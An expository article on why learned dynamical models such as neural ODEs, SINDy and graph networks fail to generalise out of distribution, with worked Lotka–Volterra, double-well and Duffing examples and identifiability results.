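# Out-of-distribution generalisation of learned dynamical models

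## Learned dynamical models and interaction terms

A dynamical system, such as a pendulum, a chemical reaction or the fish in a lake, is one whose state changes over time according to a rule. The rule for a pendulum is known from physics, but for most ecosystems, brains and epidemics, researchers have to estimate it from recordings. A learned dynamical model is a neural network or equation, fitted to such recordings, that predicts how the system's state changes.

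Out-of-distribution (OOD) generalisation is the ability of a learned dynamical model to stay accurate under conditions that differ from those that produced its training data, such as a starting state absent from the recordings or a stronger link between two parts of the system. Some papers call this "out-of-domain" generalisation. Learned models often lack this ability even when they fit their training data almost perfectly.

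### States, vector fields and flow maps

The state of a system is the list of numbers that settles what it does next. In the Lotka–Volterra model of predators and prey there are two such numbers, the density of prey x and the density of predators y, and two equations give their rates of change:

dx/dt = αx − βxy

dy/dt = δxy − γy

Prey multiply at rate α and die when they meet predators, at a rate set by β. Predators multiply by eating prey, at a rate set by δ, and die at rate γ. The values here are α = 1.5, β = 1, γ = 3 and δ = 1, as in the experiments in *MPINeuralODE* (Yang, Malpica-Morales and colleagues, 2026), which tried to recover these equations from data.

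At the state (4, 1.5), the prey's rate is 6 − 6 = 0 and the predators' is 6 − 4.5 = 1.5, so for an instant the prey population is steady while the predator population increases. The vector field is the function that gives the rate of change at every state, and it can be pictured as an arrow at each point of the plane. A trajectory is the path a state traces as it follows the arrows. The flow map takes a state directly to the state a fixed time later.

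For the equation dx/dt = −x, the vector field is −x, and the flow map over one unit of time multiplies x by e⁻¹, about 0.37. Lotka–Volterra has no such simple formula, so a computer has to approximate the flow map by taking small steps along the vector field. With a crude step of 0.1, the state (4, 1.5) moves to (4, 1.65) and then to (3.94, 1.815). Practical solvers use more accurate steps and estimate their error as they go.

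Both rates are zero when x(1.5 − y) = 0 and y(x − 3) = 0, which happens only at extinction, (0, 0), and at the equilibrium (3, 1.5). From any other state with both species present, the populations cycle. When prey are plentiful, predators increase, eat the prey down and then starve, and the prey recover. Each trajectory returns exactly to its starting point, so closed orbits nested around the equilibrium fill the region where both populations are positive. The prey population ranges from about 2.18 to 4 on the orbit through (4, 1.5), and from about 1.22 to 6 on the orbit through (6, 1.5).

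The orbits close because the system conserves a quantity, which Yang and colleagues call the Hamiltonian:

H = δx − γ ln x + βy − α ln y

With the values above, the rate of change of H is (x − 3)(1.5 − y) + (y − 1.5)(x − 3), which is zero everywhere. H is therefore constant along each orbit. It equals 0.596 at the equilibrium, 0.733 on the orbit through (4, 1.5) and 1.517 on the orbit through (6, 1.5). If H drifts along a model's predicted trajectory, the model is wrong.

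### Fitting a model to recordings

To fit a model, a researcher chooses a function with adjustable numbers, its parameters. If the function stands for the vector field, a solver integrates it from the first recorded state. If it stands for the flow map, the computer applies it over and over. Either way the result is a predicted trajectory, and the loss measures how far it misses the recorded one, commonly by the mean squared error

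(1/N) Σᵢ ‖z_pred(tᵢ) − z_true(tᵢ)‖²

over the N recorded times tᵢ. An optimiser then shifts the parameters a little in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this many thousands of times.

A vector field can be learned by estimating rates of change from differences between successive recordings and fitting the function to those estimates directly. Hu, Cui and Yang (2025), in *Learning interpretable network dynamics via universal neural symbolic regression*, found that this took less computation and was more stable than integrating at every training step. However, Prokop and Gelens (2025), in their review *Data-driven discovery of dynamical models in biology*, warn that numerical differentiation amplifies the noise in real measurements.

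Many models are trained on single steps but used for rollouts, which are long predictions made by feeding a model its own outputs. Small errors accumulate along a rollout. In *Learning to Simulate Complex Physics with Graph Networks*, Sanchez-Gonzalez, Godwin and colleagues (2020) tested a simulator of water made of up to 13,000 particles. Its mean squared error was 8.66 × 10⁻⁹ for one step and 10.1 × 10⁻³ for rollouts of up to 800 steps, about a million times larger. They attribute part of the problem to the model being trained on true states but receiving its own slightly wrong ones during a rollout. Even a test that starts from familiar conditions can therefore take a model away from its training data.

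### The main families of model

Hess, Götz and Durstewitz (2026), in *Parallel-in-Time Training of Recurrent Neural Networks for Dynamical Systems Reconstruction*, sort the methods by whether they approximate the vector field or the flow.

Of the models that learn a vector field, the neural ordinary differential equation, or neural ODE, is the most flexible. A network outputs the rate of change, and a standard solver turns it into a trajectory. Chen, Rubanova and colleagues (2018) showed in *Neural Ordinary Differential Equations* how to train the network through any solver by solving a second equation backwards in time, which avoids storing the solver's intermediate steps.

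Equation-fitting methods use an explicit formula where a neural ODE uses a network. The best-known is SINDy (sparse identification of nonlinear dynamics), introduced by Brunton, Proctor and Kutz (2015) in *Discovering governing equations from data*. It fits a coefficient to each term in a library of candidates by least squares, deletes the terms with small coefficients, and refits until the set of terms stops changing. For a two-species system, the library 1, x, y, x², xy, y² gives twelve coefficients, of which Lotka–Volterra needs only four. If the library lacks a term that the true equations contain, SINDy can at best approximate them.

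Recurrent networks are among the models that learn the flow. They carry a hidden state, a vector that stores information about earlier inputs, from each time step to the next and compute predictions from it. Training passes the error back through every step of a sequence, and on chaotic data the resulting gradients can explode. Hess and colleagues counter this by mixing recorded states into the network's own state during training.

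*Reservoir as a Dynamical System* (Jalan, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes a reservoir computer as a recurrent network whose internal connections are random and fixed. Only the final readout is trained, by a single regression. Fitting the network therefore takes very little computation, but its accuracy can depend heavily on settings such as the strength of the random connections.

Graph networks suit systems made of many parts. Each part is a node, and an edge joins any two parts that may affect each other. One shared network computes a message for every edge, each node combines the messages it receives, and a second shared network updates the node. The water simulator of Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues works this way, with a node for each particle and edges between nearby particles. Because all edges share one message function, the same model can run on a different number of particles.

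### Self-dynamics and interactions

Graph networks reflect an assumption about how systems of many parts work, and one equation states it:

dxᵢ/dt = L(xᵢ) + Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ Q(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Here xᵢ is the state of unit i, which might be a species, a neuron or a town in an epidemic. L is the self-dynamics, the part of the unit's rate of change that depends only on its own state. Q is the interaction term, the contribution of one partner j. A is the adjacency matrix, which records which units interact. Aᵢⱼ is zero if j has no effect on i, and otherwise one or a weight. Vasiliauskaite and Antulov-Fantulin (2024), in *Stretched and measured neural predictions of complex network dynamics*, use a slightly more general version that can combine the partners' effects by an operation other than a sum. They list biochemical, epidemic, gene-regulatory and neuronal models among its special cases, and note that it leaves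 out random and non-local dynamics.

An epidemic is a simple example. Let xᵢ be the infected share of town i. Recovery gives L(xᵢ) = −xᵢ, and infection from a neighbouring town gives Q(xᵢ, xⱼ) = D(1 − xᵢ)xⱼ, since only the healthy share 1 − xᵢ can catch the disease. The coupling strength D scales the interaction. If a new road joins two towns, an entry of A changes from zero to one while L and Q stay the same.

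Hu and colleagues point out that separating L from Q leaves functions of fewer variables to learn. For a hundred units with one number each, the undivided vector field is a function of a hundred variables, whereas L takes one variable and Q takes two. If all units obey the same rules, L and Q are the only functions to learn. However, A is not always known in advance. *Learning Networked Dynamical Systems via Neural ODE-based Graph Structure Inference* (2026) describes the circular problem this creates, in which inferring the right connections requires an accurate model of the dynamics, which in turn requires the right connections.

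Lotka–Volterra fits the equation with two units, prey and predators, that obey different rules. The self-dynamics are 1.5x for the prey and −3y for the predators. The interaction terms are −xy for the prey and +xy for the predators, with coupling strengths β and δ, and A links each species to the other. Without the interaction terms, the prey grow as e^(1.5t) and the predators die out as e^(−3t). The populations cycle only because they are coupled, so a small error in a model's interaction terms also makes its long-run behaviour wrong.

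### Attractors, basins, bifurcations and the Jacobian

Most systems of practical interest settle into a set of states called an attractor, unlike Lotka–Volterra, where nothing pulls a disturbed state back to its old orbit. The starting states that lead to an attractor form its basin. *Out-of-Domain Generalization in Dynamical Systems Reconstruction* (Göring, Hess and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a neuron model with two attractors, a resting voltage and a repeating cycle of spikes. The starting state determines which one the neuron settles into.

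A smaller example is the double-well equation

dx/dt = −(x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3)

The rate is zero at 1, 2 and 3. It is negative just below 2 and positive just above, so states move away from 2 and towards the attractors at 1 and 3. The basin of 1 is everything below 2, and the basin of 3 is everything above 2.

The Jacobian, the matrix of partial derivatives of the vector field, makes "move away" and "towards" precise. In one dimension it is the slope. At x = 1 and x = 3 the slope is −2, so a small deviation shrinks as e^(−2t). At x = 2 it is +1, so a small deviation grows as e^t. With several variables, the eigenvalues of the matrix replace the slope. Small deviations die out if all the eigenvalues have negative real parts, and imaginary parts mean rotation. For a flow map, deviations die out if every eigenvalue has magnitude below one. At the Lotka–Volterra equilibrium the Jacobian has rows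 (0, −3) and (1.5, 0), with eigenvalues ±2.12i, so small deviations rotate with a period of 2π/2.12 ≈ 2.96 without growing or decaying. Larger orbits take longer, so the period of about 5.13 that Yang and colleagues quote can hold only for an orbit of one particular size.

A control parameter is a constant in the equations that differs between versions of a system. A bifurcation, or tipping point, is a value of that parameter at which the long-run behaviour changes in kind. For example, consider two double-well units, each adding D times its own state to the other's rate of change. *Applicability of spatial early warning signals to complex network dynamics* uses a model of this form, with random noise added, on larger networks. If both units start at 1, they settle near 1.14, still in the low state, when D = 0.2, but climb to about 3.32 when D = 0.3. The low attractor disappears at D ≈ 0.278,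 separating two regimes, each a range of conditions with one qualitative kind of long-run behaviour. A model fitted only to recordings with D below 0.278 would have to predict a jump that none of them contains. Other bifurcations turn a steady state into a lasting oscillation; Prokop and Gelens give the cell cycle as an example.

### The next orbit out

Brunton and colleagues use the history of astronomy to illustrate the difficulty. Kepler fitted ellipses to the best planetary data of his day. The ellipses were accurate for the planets but could not predict how a body would respond to a push. Newton's law could, which let engineers use it to land a spacecraft on the Moon. The hope is that a dynamical model trained on ellipses will learn something like Newton's law.

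Suppose the training data come from the Lotka–Volterra orbit through (4, 1.5). A neural ODE can fit that orbit accurately without an explicit xy term, because it only needs the right derivatives along the orbit. At (6, 1.5), on an orbit further out, the true rate of change of the predators is 9 − 4.5 = 4.5. No training point lies near that state, so the training loss is the same whether the network outputs 4.5, 2 or −1 there. If the learned derivatives around that state point slightly inward, the predicted populations spiral towards the equilibrium instead of cycling. Yang and colleagues saw artificial spirals when they started a well-fitted neural ODE from new states.

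## What can change between training and use

The neural ODE of Yang and colleagues went wrong when only the starting state changed. Many other things can change between training and use. We can sort these changes by which part of the equation dxᵢ/dt = L(xᵢ) + Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ Q(xᵢ, xⱼ) they affect.

### Which part of the equation changes

The starting state can change while the equation stays the same. Mouli, Alam and Ribeiro (2023), in *MetaPhysiCa*, trained models on damped pendulums released at up to 90 degrees from the hanging position, then tested them on pendulums released within 6 degrees of upside down. The torque from gravity increases with the angle up to 90 degrees and decreases beyond it, so the training data cover only the range where it increases.

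The new state may also lie in a basin that is missing from the training data. In the double-well equation, for example, every training recording may start below 2, while the test starts at 2.1, in the basin of 3. Göring and colleagues treat each basin as a separate domain because trajectories in different basins have different long-run statistics. They prove that flexible models generally cannot infer the dynamics in an unvisited basin.

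A control parameter can change between training and use. For example, the coupling strength D between towns falls when people keep their distance during an epidemic. Such a change usually affects only a small part of the system. Trede, Doll and colleagues note in *Topological Out-of-Domain Generalization in Dynamical Systems Reconstruction* (2026) that many physical and biological equations have the form f₀(x) + p f₁(x), where p is the parameter, and that p typically appears in only a few entries of the Jacobian. In the Lotka–Volterra equations, β appears in two of the four entries, α − βy and −βx. A steady inflow of new prey would appear in none of them, because it adds the same amount to the prey's rate of change at every state.

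The network A changes when a new road connects two towns. Adding a town or a second species of predator adds a unit and its connections, and catching every predator removes a unit. These changes can push the other units into new states. In *When do neural ordinary differential equations generalize on complex networks?*, Laber, Eliassi-Rad and Klein (2026) found that a unit's state grows with its number of neighbours in three of the five systems they simulated, so the best-connected units in a large network can have states outside the range covered by a small training network.

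The interaction function Q can also change. Suppose each predator used to eat in proportion to the number of prey, but now gets full. The term −βxy becomes −βxy/(1 + hx), and each predator's consumption levels off at β/h as prey increase. No values of the constants in the original equations reproduce this.

In practice, several things often change at once. *Test-time Generalization for Physics through Neural Operator Splitting* (2026) distinguishes parameter values not seen in training from combinations of physical effects that appear only separately in the training data.

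### The same law in new states, or a new law

In the first two cases, a new starting state or a new basin, the vector field stays the same, but the system visits states that the recordings didn't cover. In the other cases, the vector field itself changes, so the rate of change is different for at least one state.

*Towards out of distribution generalization for problems in mechanics* (2022) defines covariate shift as a change in the distribution of inputs while the relation between input and output stays fixed. *A Primer on Domain Adaptation* (2020) defines concept shift as a change in that relation. For a model of a vector field, the input is the state and the output is the rate of change.

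Recordings alone do not always show whether a system is visiting different states (covariate shift) or following different dynamics (concept shift). *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) shows that the usual measure of concept shift is ill-defined when the old and new inputs do not cover the same region. If the old and new recordings share no states, their rates of change cannot be compared at the same state.

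Whether a change affects the law or only its input also depends on what the model takes as input. A new road changes the vector field of the whole system but leaves L and Q the same, so for a graph network that receives A as an input, the road changes only the input. Similarly, f(x, y, β) is one fixed law, and a new value of β is a new input to it.

### Halving β

Suppose a network has learned the Lotka–Volterra vector field perfectly at a predation rate of β = 1, with only the two densities (x, y) as input. The prey then find better hiding places, which lowers β to 0.5. The predators' equilibrium, α/β, rises from 1.5 to 3.0, while the prey's equilibrium, γ/δ, stays at 3. At the old equilibrium (3, 1.5), the prey's true rate of change is now 4.5 − 2.25 = 2.25, but the network still outputs zero because its input has not changed. Started from that state, it predicts a constant predator density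 of 1.5, while the true density oscillates between 1.5 and about 5.27.

An autonomous model, whose rates of change depend only on the current state, makes one prediction per state. The correct prediction at (3, 1.5) is 0 in the old world and 2.25 in the new one, so the model's absolute errors there must add up to at least 2.25, however much it is trained.

Adding recordings from the new world to the training data only shifts some of the error to the original world. If both sets of recordings cover the same states equally, the mean squared error is lowest at the average of the two vector fields. That average is the Lotka–Volterra field with β = 0.75, whose equilibrium of 2.0 predators is wrong in both worlds. More generally, according to *LEADS* (Yin, Ayed and colleagues, 2021), a single model fitted to several environments at once becomes an average that usually performs poorly.

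To do better, the model needs an input that differs between the two worlds and so signals the change. This can be β itself, supplied as a third input, or recent observations from which β can be estimated. For example, if the prey density rises from 3 to about 3.0225 within 0.01 time units, its rate of change is about 2.25, and solving the prey equation for β gives (1.5 − 2.25/3)/1.5 = 0.5. With noisy measurements, estimating β takes a longer window of observations.

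A model needs some signal in its inputs that the dynamics have changed, but this may not be enough. A network that received the parameter β as an input but only saw β = 1 in training has no data on how the rates depend on β. When there is no signal at all, the only remedy is new data. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023), which studies a different statistical problem, argues more generally that no learner can be robust to arbitrary changes in the relation between inputs and outputs, and that coping with them takes a later phase of learning.

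### Interpolation and extrapolation in two domains

Wang, Maddix and colleagues ran an early set of experiments on signalled changes in *Learning Dynamical Systems Requires Rethinking Generalization* (2020). They tested four models: a recurrent sequence-to-sequence network, a fully connected network, a Transformer and a neural ODE. Each forecast from a window of past values, so a changed constant affected the input. They counted a test as interpolation if its range lay inside the training range and as extrapolation otherwise. They made this distinction separately for the data domain (the observed values) and the parameter domain (the constants and starting values).

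The data-domain test used 2,000 sine waves with random frequencies and phases. The models took 30 points as input and predicted the next 30. Their root-mean-square errors were between 0.009 and 0.016 on new waves from the same range, and between 1.088 and 1.554 when those waves were shifted up by 1. A model that predicted the unshifted wave perfectly would have had an error of exactly 1, so all four models did worse than that. Strictly, this test mixes the two kinds of change, because a wave that oscillates around 1 obeys an equation with a different resting point.

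For the parameter domain they generated 6,000 series from each of three systems: four competing species (a relative of the predator–prey model), the FitzHugh–Nagumo model of a neuron, and the SEIR model of an epidemic. In each system they changed one kind of constant and rescaled the series so that observed values covered the same range in training and test. The fuller version, *Bridging Physics-based and Data-driven modeling for Learning Dynamical Systems* (2020), adds a fifth method, AutoODE, which starts from the correct equation and fits its constants to the start of each test series. Each cell below gives the error inside the training range, then outside it.

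| Model | Four species, carrying capacity k (0–250, then 250–300) | Neuron, constant c (1.5–5, then 0.5–1.5) | Epidemic, transmission rate β (0.45–0.9, then 0.3–0.45) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence-to-sequence | 0.050, 0.215 | 0.093, 0.738 | 1.12, 4.14 |
| Fully connected | 0.078, 0.227 | 0.057, 0.402 | 1.04, 3.20 |
| Transformer | 0.074, 0.231 | 0.102, 0.548 | 1.09, 4.23 |
| Neural ODE | 0.091, 0.196 | 0.163, 0.689 | 1.25, 3.27 |
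| AutoODE | 0.057, 0.054 | 0.059, 0.058 | 0.89, 0.91 |

The four networks' errors grew by a factor of 2.2 to 7.9 on the new ranges, even though these begin right where the training ranges end. With new starting values, the errors grew by a factor of 1.9 to 4.3. AutoODE's error stayed steady, which rules out the explanation that the series outside the training ranges are simply harder to predict. However, AutoODE started with the right equation and needs to be refitted for every series.

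Wang and colleagues began this work after a puzzle in forecasting COVID-19 in the United States. For the week of 13 July 2020, the best network's average error in each state's count of infections was 4,155, against 818 for their equation-based model. By late August the errors were much closer, at 559 and 514. They suggest that July's case numbers were above the training range and that contact rates were also changing, but the two effects cannot be separated using the real data. They concluded that the training set has to cover both the data and the parameters of the test.

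### What later tests added

Mouli and colleagues tested models first with new starting states, and then with new starting states and new constants together. In their epidemic test, ten times more people could catch the disease at the start than in training. A neural ODE's error, measured relative to the natural spread of the data, rose from 0.005 to 1.139. Always predicting the average would give an error of 1. When the constants were also about 1.5 times higher, the error was 1.073, so changing them made little difference to a model that had already failed. Methods designed to adapt to new constants did no better. A method that combined partly known physics with a neural network scored 0.544 with only the starting states changed and 0.898 with both changed. Their own method, which picks a few terms from a library and refits the constants to the opening of each test series, scored 0.019 and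 0.100.

Later tests have measured how error grows under changes less drastic than a tenfold one. *LEON* (2026) tested a Transformer on pendulums started with more and more energy. The Transformer's median error in the angle over eight seconds was 0.030 at the training energies, then 0.242, 0.908 and 1.643 as the energy rose. *No Epoch Like the Present* (2026) trained 336 climate emulators, which are fast learned substitutes for parts of a climate model. Each was trained on one season in one region and tested on the other seasons. Across 1,008 tests, the error rose steadily with the distance between the training and test distributions. The emulators lost accuracy even though the physics of the atmosphere is the same in every season.

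Generalising across a tipping point is even harder. In 2026, Trede and colleagues still called prediction beyond the observed regimes "essentially unresolved", and offered a partial solution.

### A neural ODE that carries over to changing dark energy

In at least one case, a neural ODE has worked on a changed system with almost no loss of accuracy. Taylor (2025), in *Computing Nonlinear Power Spectra Across Dynamical Dark Energy Model Space*, trained a neural ODE only on universes with a constant density of dark energy, the name for whatever is speeding up the expansion of the universe, and then used it on universes where that density changes over time. Standard cosmology assumes a constant density, but recent measurements hint that it may change.

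The state in Taylor's model is the matter power spectrum P, here 30 numbers that measure how strongly matter clumps at 30 different length scales. The neural ODE is

dP/dz = f(P, H(z), ln ρ(z), z)

where z is the redshift, which labels cosmic time and falls to zero today, H is the rate at which the universe expands, and ρ is the mean density of matter. Taylor trained ten networks on 120,000 spectra from BACCO, a fast emulator of cosmological simulations, and averaged their predictions. Over about nine billion years of cosmic history, the error stayed below 3% for ten standard universes that the networks had not seen. For ten universes with changing dark energy it stayed below 4%.

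The reason lies in how structure grows. While the clumps are still weak, the excess density δ at each length scale obeys

δ̈ + 2Hδ̇ − 4πGρδ = 0

where the dots mean derivatives with respect to time. Gravity pulls matter together through ρ, and expansion slows this down through H. Dark energy enters only through its effect on H. Taylor assumes that the same holds for the full power spectrum, which makes f the same function in both kinds of universe. The change in dark energy is signalled, because H is an input.

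The inputs also stay inside the training range. Cosmologists describe dark energy by a number w, which is −1 when its density is constant. In one example universe, w is −1.1, matter makes up 35% of the total density today, and the Hubble constant h, today's expansion rate in cosmologists' usual units, is 0.65. At z = 1, a standard universe with 39.9% matter and h = 0.609 has the same H and ρ, and adjusting its overall clumpiness makes P match too. Taylor's training ranges were 23–40% for matter and 0.6–0.8 for h, so the matching universe is only just inside them. A different standard universe matches at each redshift, but this is not a problem because the network predicts the change at one instant at a time.

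The demonstration is limited because each run with changing dark energy started from the correct spectrum for that universe, BACCO supplied both the training data and the reference answers, and w today stayed within 0.15 of −1. Taylor expects the method to fail if w oscillates too quickly for the redshifts sampled in training, or if the inputs leave the range of the standard universes. Taylor therefore urges simulators to keep covering standard universes well outside what current data favour.

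### New regimes with familiar inputs

The dark-energy result fits the halved-β example once the inputs are chosen well. Let v = βy, the rate at which each prey animal dies from predation. Multiplying the predator equation by β gives

dx/dt = αx − xv

dv/dt = δxv − γv

and β has disappeared. A network trained on (x, v) at β = 1 is equally right at β = 0.5, as long as the new orbit lies among the training orbits. Its equilibrium of v = 1.5 converts to 1.5/0.5 = 3.0 predators. Someone still has to supply the new β for the conversion, but the learned function never meets anything new. A new regime in the world need not be a new input for the model.

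Climate researchers deliberately choose input variables whose range changes little as the climate warms. Specific humidity, the share of water vapour in the air, has an upper limit that rises almost exponentially with temperature, so a warmer climate produces values that no present-day record contains. Relative humidity is specific humidity divided by that limit, and it stays mostly between 0 and 1 in any climate. In *Climate-Invariant Machine Learning*, Beucler, Gentine and colleagues (2021) transformed their inputs in this way and trained networks on simulations 4 degrees cooler than today's climate. The networks stayed accurate in simulations up to 4 degrees warmer than today's. An earlier network that used the original inputs had made large errors at 4 degrees above its training climate. *CERA* (2025) instead learns the transformation from data, which needs inputs from the warmer climate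 but no outputs.

Neural weather models can fail on events stronger than any in their training data, but a record at one place can be an ordinary input for a model trained on the whole globe. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues retrained the neural weather model FourCastNet without any Category 3–5 tropical cyclones in its data, and it could not accurately forecast Category 5 storms. When they removed the strong storms from only one ocean basin, the model showed promise in forecasting them there, since its training data still included similar storms from elsewhere. In 2024 Dubai had rainfall about twice the highest value for its region in the training data, and the review *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (2026) reports that two neural models predicted it up to eight days ahead. The proposed explanation is that the training data contained dynamically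 similar events in other parts of the world. *Beyond the record* (2026) also disputes the claim that AI models generally fail beyond historical extremes.

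## Why fitting the trajectories does not determine the law

Taylor's dark-energy model worked in a new regime because its inputs there stayed within the range of its training data. Outside that range, the training loss does not constrain a model's outputs, so many different laws can reproduce the same recordings exactly and disagree elsewhere. This is called underdetermination. A law is identifiable from a set of recordings if it is the only law in a given class of candidates that fits them. Identifiability therefore depends on the class as well as the recordings.

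Two small examples follow. Both are illustrations worked out here, not published experiments.

### One orbit, many laws

With the same constants as before, the Lotka–Volterra equations have an orbit through (1, 1). Both logarithms in H are zero there, so H = 1 + 1 = 2, and H stays at 2 along the whole orbit. The prey population ranges from about 0.95 to 6.90. Suppose we record this orbit without noise and as densely as we like.

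Now add an extra term to the true vector field f:

g(x, y) = f(x, y) + (H(x, y) − 2) · u(x, y)

Here u is any smooth function that outputs two numbers. H − 2 is zero at every recorded state, so g and f give the same rates of change and the same trajectory. Both have zero training loss, and more measurements of this orbit cannot distinguish them.

The two laws differ away from the orbit. With u = (1, 0), the extra term adds H − 2 to the prey's rate of change. At the true equilibrium (3, 1.5), H is about 0.60, so the altered field there is about (−1.40, 0) instead of (0, 0). The altered law has an equilibrium at about (3, 1.06) instead.

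The altered law also changes the long-run behaviour, because H − 2 now changes at the rate (H − 2)(1 − 3/x). Prey density averages 3 over a cycle, since the predators' growth rate, x − 3, has to average zero. The average of 3/x is then greater than 1, so 1 − 3/x is negative on average and H − 2 shrinks. Populations that start near the training orbit drift onto it, whereas in the true system each would stay on its own orbit. With u = (−1, 0) the drift reverses, and populations that start just inside the orbit begin to spiral inwards, much like the false spirals that Yang and colleagues saw in a trained neural ODE.

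Recording a second orbit helps only a little. On the orbit through (6, 1.5), H is 1.517, so the altered prey rate at that point is −0.48 instead of 0, and the error would show up in the new recording. But the extra term (H − 2)(H − 1.517)u is zero on both orbits, so neither recording would reveal it. Multiplying in one such factor per orbit gives an undetectable term for any finite number of orbits.

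### Two units in step

The second example concerns interactions. Two identical units, such as two ponds with the same species of fish, obey

dx₁/dt = x₁(1 − x₁) + K(x₂ − x₁)

dx₂/dt = x₂(1 − x₂) + K(x₁ − x₂)

Each population grows towards 1 on its own, and fish move from the fuller pond to the emptier one at a rate set by K. If both ponds start with the same density, the coupling term is zero. The two densities then change at the same rate, so they stay equal and the coupling term stays zero. However long the recording, K = 0.5 and K = 50 both fit it perfectly, and so does K = 0, which removes the coupling.

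Suppose the true value is K = 0.5 and a flood leaves the densities at 0.2 and 0.8. The true rate for the first pond is 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.46, but a model without coupling predicts 0.16. For the second pond the true rate is 0.16 − 0.3 = −0.14, so the model's prediction of 0.16 has the wrong sign.

The recording leaves more than one constant open. It fits any interaction function that is zero when the two states are equal. (An interaction that is not zero can also be confused with the self-dynamics, which is a separate difficulty.)

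### When one trajectory is enough

Göring and colleagues proved theorems about this kind of question. They call a learning problem strictly learnable if every model in the candidate class that has zero error on the training domain also has zero error on the test domain. The domains are again basins, and the error measures how much the model's long-run trajectory statistics and attractors differ from those of the true system.

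Their positive result covers SINDy, which fits coefficients to a library of candidate terms and keeps only the large ones. With the library 1, x, y, x², xy, y², each recorded state gives one linear equation for the prey:

dx/dt = ξ₁ + ξ₂x + ξ₃y + ξ₄x² + ξ₅xy + ξ₆y²

The recording supplies x, y and an estimate of dx/dt, and the six coefficients ξ are the unknowns, with six more for the predators.

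By the theorem, a single trajectory from one basin can identify the vector field everywhere. This requires that the library contain the right terms and that no combination of library terms be zero along the whole trajectory, unless all its coefficients are zero.

A model with zero error on the training basin must reproduce the trajectories there, including the chosen one. Suppose two sets of coefficients both reproduce the chosen trajectory. They give the same rates at every state on it, so the difference between them is a combination of library terms that is zero all along it. By the second condition, the coefficients of that combination are all zero, so the two sets are the same. The true law fits, so it is the only one that does.

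The Lotka–Volterra orbit through (1, 1) meets the second condition for the six-term library. If a combination of those terms were zero everywhere on a closed orbit, the orbit would be an ellipse. The leftmost and rightmost points of this orbit are (0.95, 1.5) and (6.90, 1.5), and its lowest and highest points are (3, 0.26) and (3, 4.58). In an ellipse both pairs would have the same midpoint, but here the midpoints are (3.93, 1.5) and (3, 2.42), so the orbit is not an ellipse. One clean recording of it therefore determines all twelve coefficients.

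A richer library can undo this. If we add ln x and ln y to the six terms, the library can express x + y − 3 ln x − 1.5 ln y − 2, which is exactly H − 2, so the altered laws from the first example are candidates again. A preference for few terms would still favour the true equations here, because the altered ones are longer. But Göring and colleagues warn that a very large library does not make up for not knowing the right terms, because it leaves the problem underdetermined again.

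They demonstrated the second condition on an invented system with two cycles. The outer cycle is the unit circle, where x² + y² − 1 = 0. On that circle, the true degree-five polynomial equations reduce to dx/dt = 2y and dy/dt = −2x, a plain rotation. With a library of polynomials up to degree six, SINDy recovered the vector field from a trajectory that included the inner cycle but not from the outer cycle. In another test, SINDy reconstructed two coexisting chaotic attractors from a trajectory on one of them, given a library that contained the right terms.

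The condition is easy to check before fitting, using a square matrix with one row and one column for each library term. Each entry is the product of the row's term and the column's term, summed over all recorded states. The condition fails if multiplying this matrix by some non-zero vector of coefficients gives zero. For points on the unit circle and polynomials up to degree three, there are three independent vectors like this, corresponding to x² + y² − 1 and its products with x and with y.

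*The Dynamics of Discoverability* (Gallo, Anselmi and Lazzari, 2026) points out that noise can make the check fail. Measurement noise moves the recorded states slightly off the circle, so no combination is exactly zero any more. The regression then returns a single answer, but that answer depends on the noise.

### A missing term

The first condition, that the library contains the right terms, is harder to meet outside textbook systems. Göring and colleagues illustrate it with the Duffing equations, which describe a damped particle in a landscape with two valleys:

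dx/dt = y

dy/dt = −0.5y + x − 0.1x³

The particle comes to rest at x = √10 ≈ 3.16 or −3.16, depending on where it starts. SINDy identified the whole vector field from data in one basin when its library included the cubic term. Otherwise, the fitted equation was at best correct only near the training data.

A short calculation shows why. Besides the friction, the particle feels a force x − 0.1x³, which is zero at −3.16, 0 and 3.16. A quadratic function can be zero at no more than two places, so no fit without the cubic term can have both valleys and the ridge between them. Take the quadratic that matches the true force's value, slope and curvature at the right-hand valley:

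−2(x − 3.16) − 0.95(x − 3.16)²

The model is excellent for small swings around the right-hand valley. At the left-hand valley, where the true force is zero, it gives a force of about −25, so it predicts that a particle that should rest there will accelerate away without limit.

A library that cannot fit even the training data is probably missing terms, but a good fit in one valley does not show that the library is complete. For systems like the climate or the brain, Göring and colleagues regard polynomials as at best a convenient simplification, and they note that SINDy fails on many empirical datasets. This is one reason researchers turn to neural networks, which need no library.

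### Any smooth vector field

A large enough neural network can approximate any smooth vector field, so the natural candidates for the law are all smooth vector fields. Göring and colleagues prove that if a system has several basins and the recordings leave one out, infinitely many of these candidates have zero error on the training basins and an error above some fixed positive size on the missing one.

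The proof builds these fields by hand, and the double-well equation is enough to illustrate it. Suppose every recording starts below 2, in the basin of 1. Choose a stretch of the other basin, say from 2.2 to 2.8. A bump function Λ(x) is a smooth function that equals 1 on an inner stretch, here from 2.4 to 2.6, and falls to 0 at the edges of the outer one. Use it to blend the true field f with a field that pulls states towards 2.5:

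g(x) = f(x) + Λ(x) · (−(x − 2.5) − f(x))

The two fields are identical below 2.2, so g fits every recording as well as f does. But a state that starts at 2.1 should climb to 3, and under g it stops at 2.5. Moving the false attractor slightly, for example to 2.45 or 2.55, gives another model that fits equally well, so there are infinitely many such models.

The theorem also assumes that the flow in the missing basin is not topologically transitive. In a topologically transitive flow, trajectories from any region eventually reach any other region. Most basins satisfy the assumption because states move towards the attractor and do not come back, which makes it possible to add a bump.

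More data of the same kind does not remove the out-of-distribution error. When Göring and colleagues trained recurrent networks on more and more data from one basin of the Duffing system, the error across both basins levelled off at a high value, but it fell quickly when the training data came from both basins.

### What the negative theorem leaves open

The theorem concerns which models the data permit, so it does not imply that a trained network will contain a false attractor at 2.5. Strict learnability requires every perfectly fitting model to generalise, so a model class could lack it even if 999 out of every 1,000 fitting models generalise. Göring and colleagues therefore also define a learnability distribution, which gives the share of fitting models at each level of test error, but the theorem does not determine those shares. Training also does not pick fitting models at random. A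 network's behaviour in an unvisited basin depends on its inductive bias, the preferences that come from its architecture, starting parameters and optimiser.

The theorem shows that a perfect fit to the trajectories is not, by itself, evidence about a basin they never visit. If a network with no built-in knowledge of the system generalises to that basin, its inductive bias must be part of the explanation.

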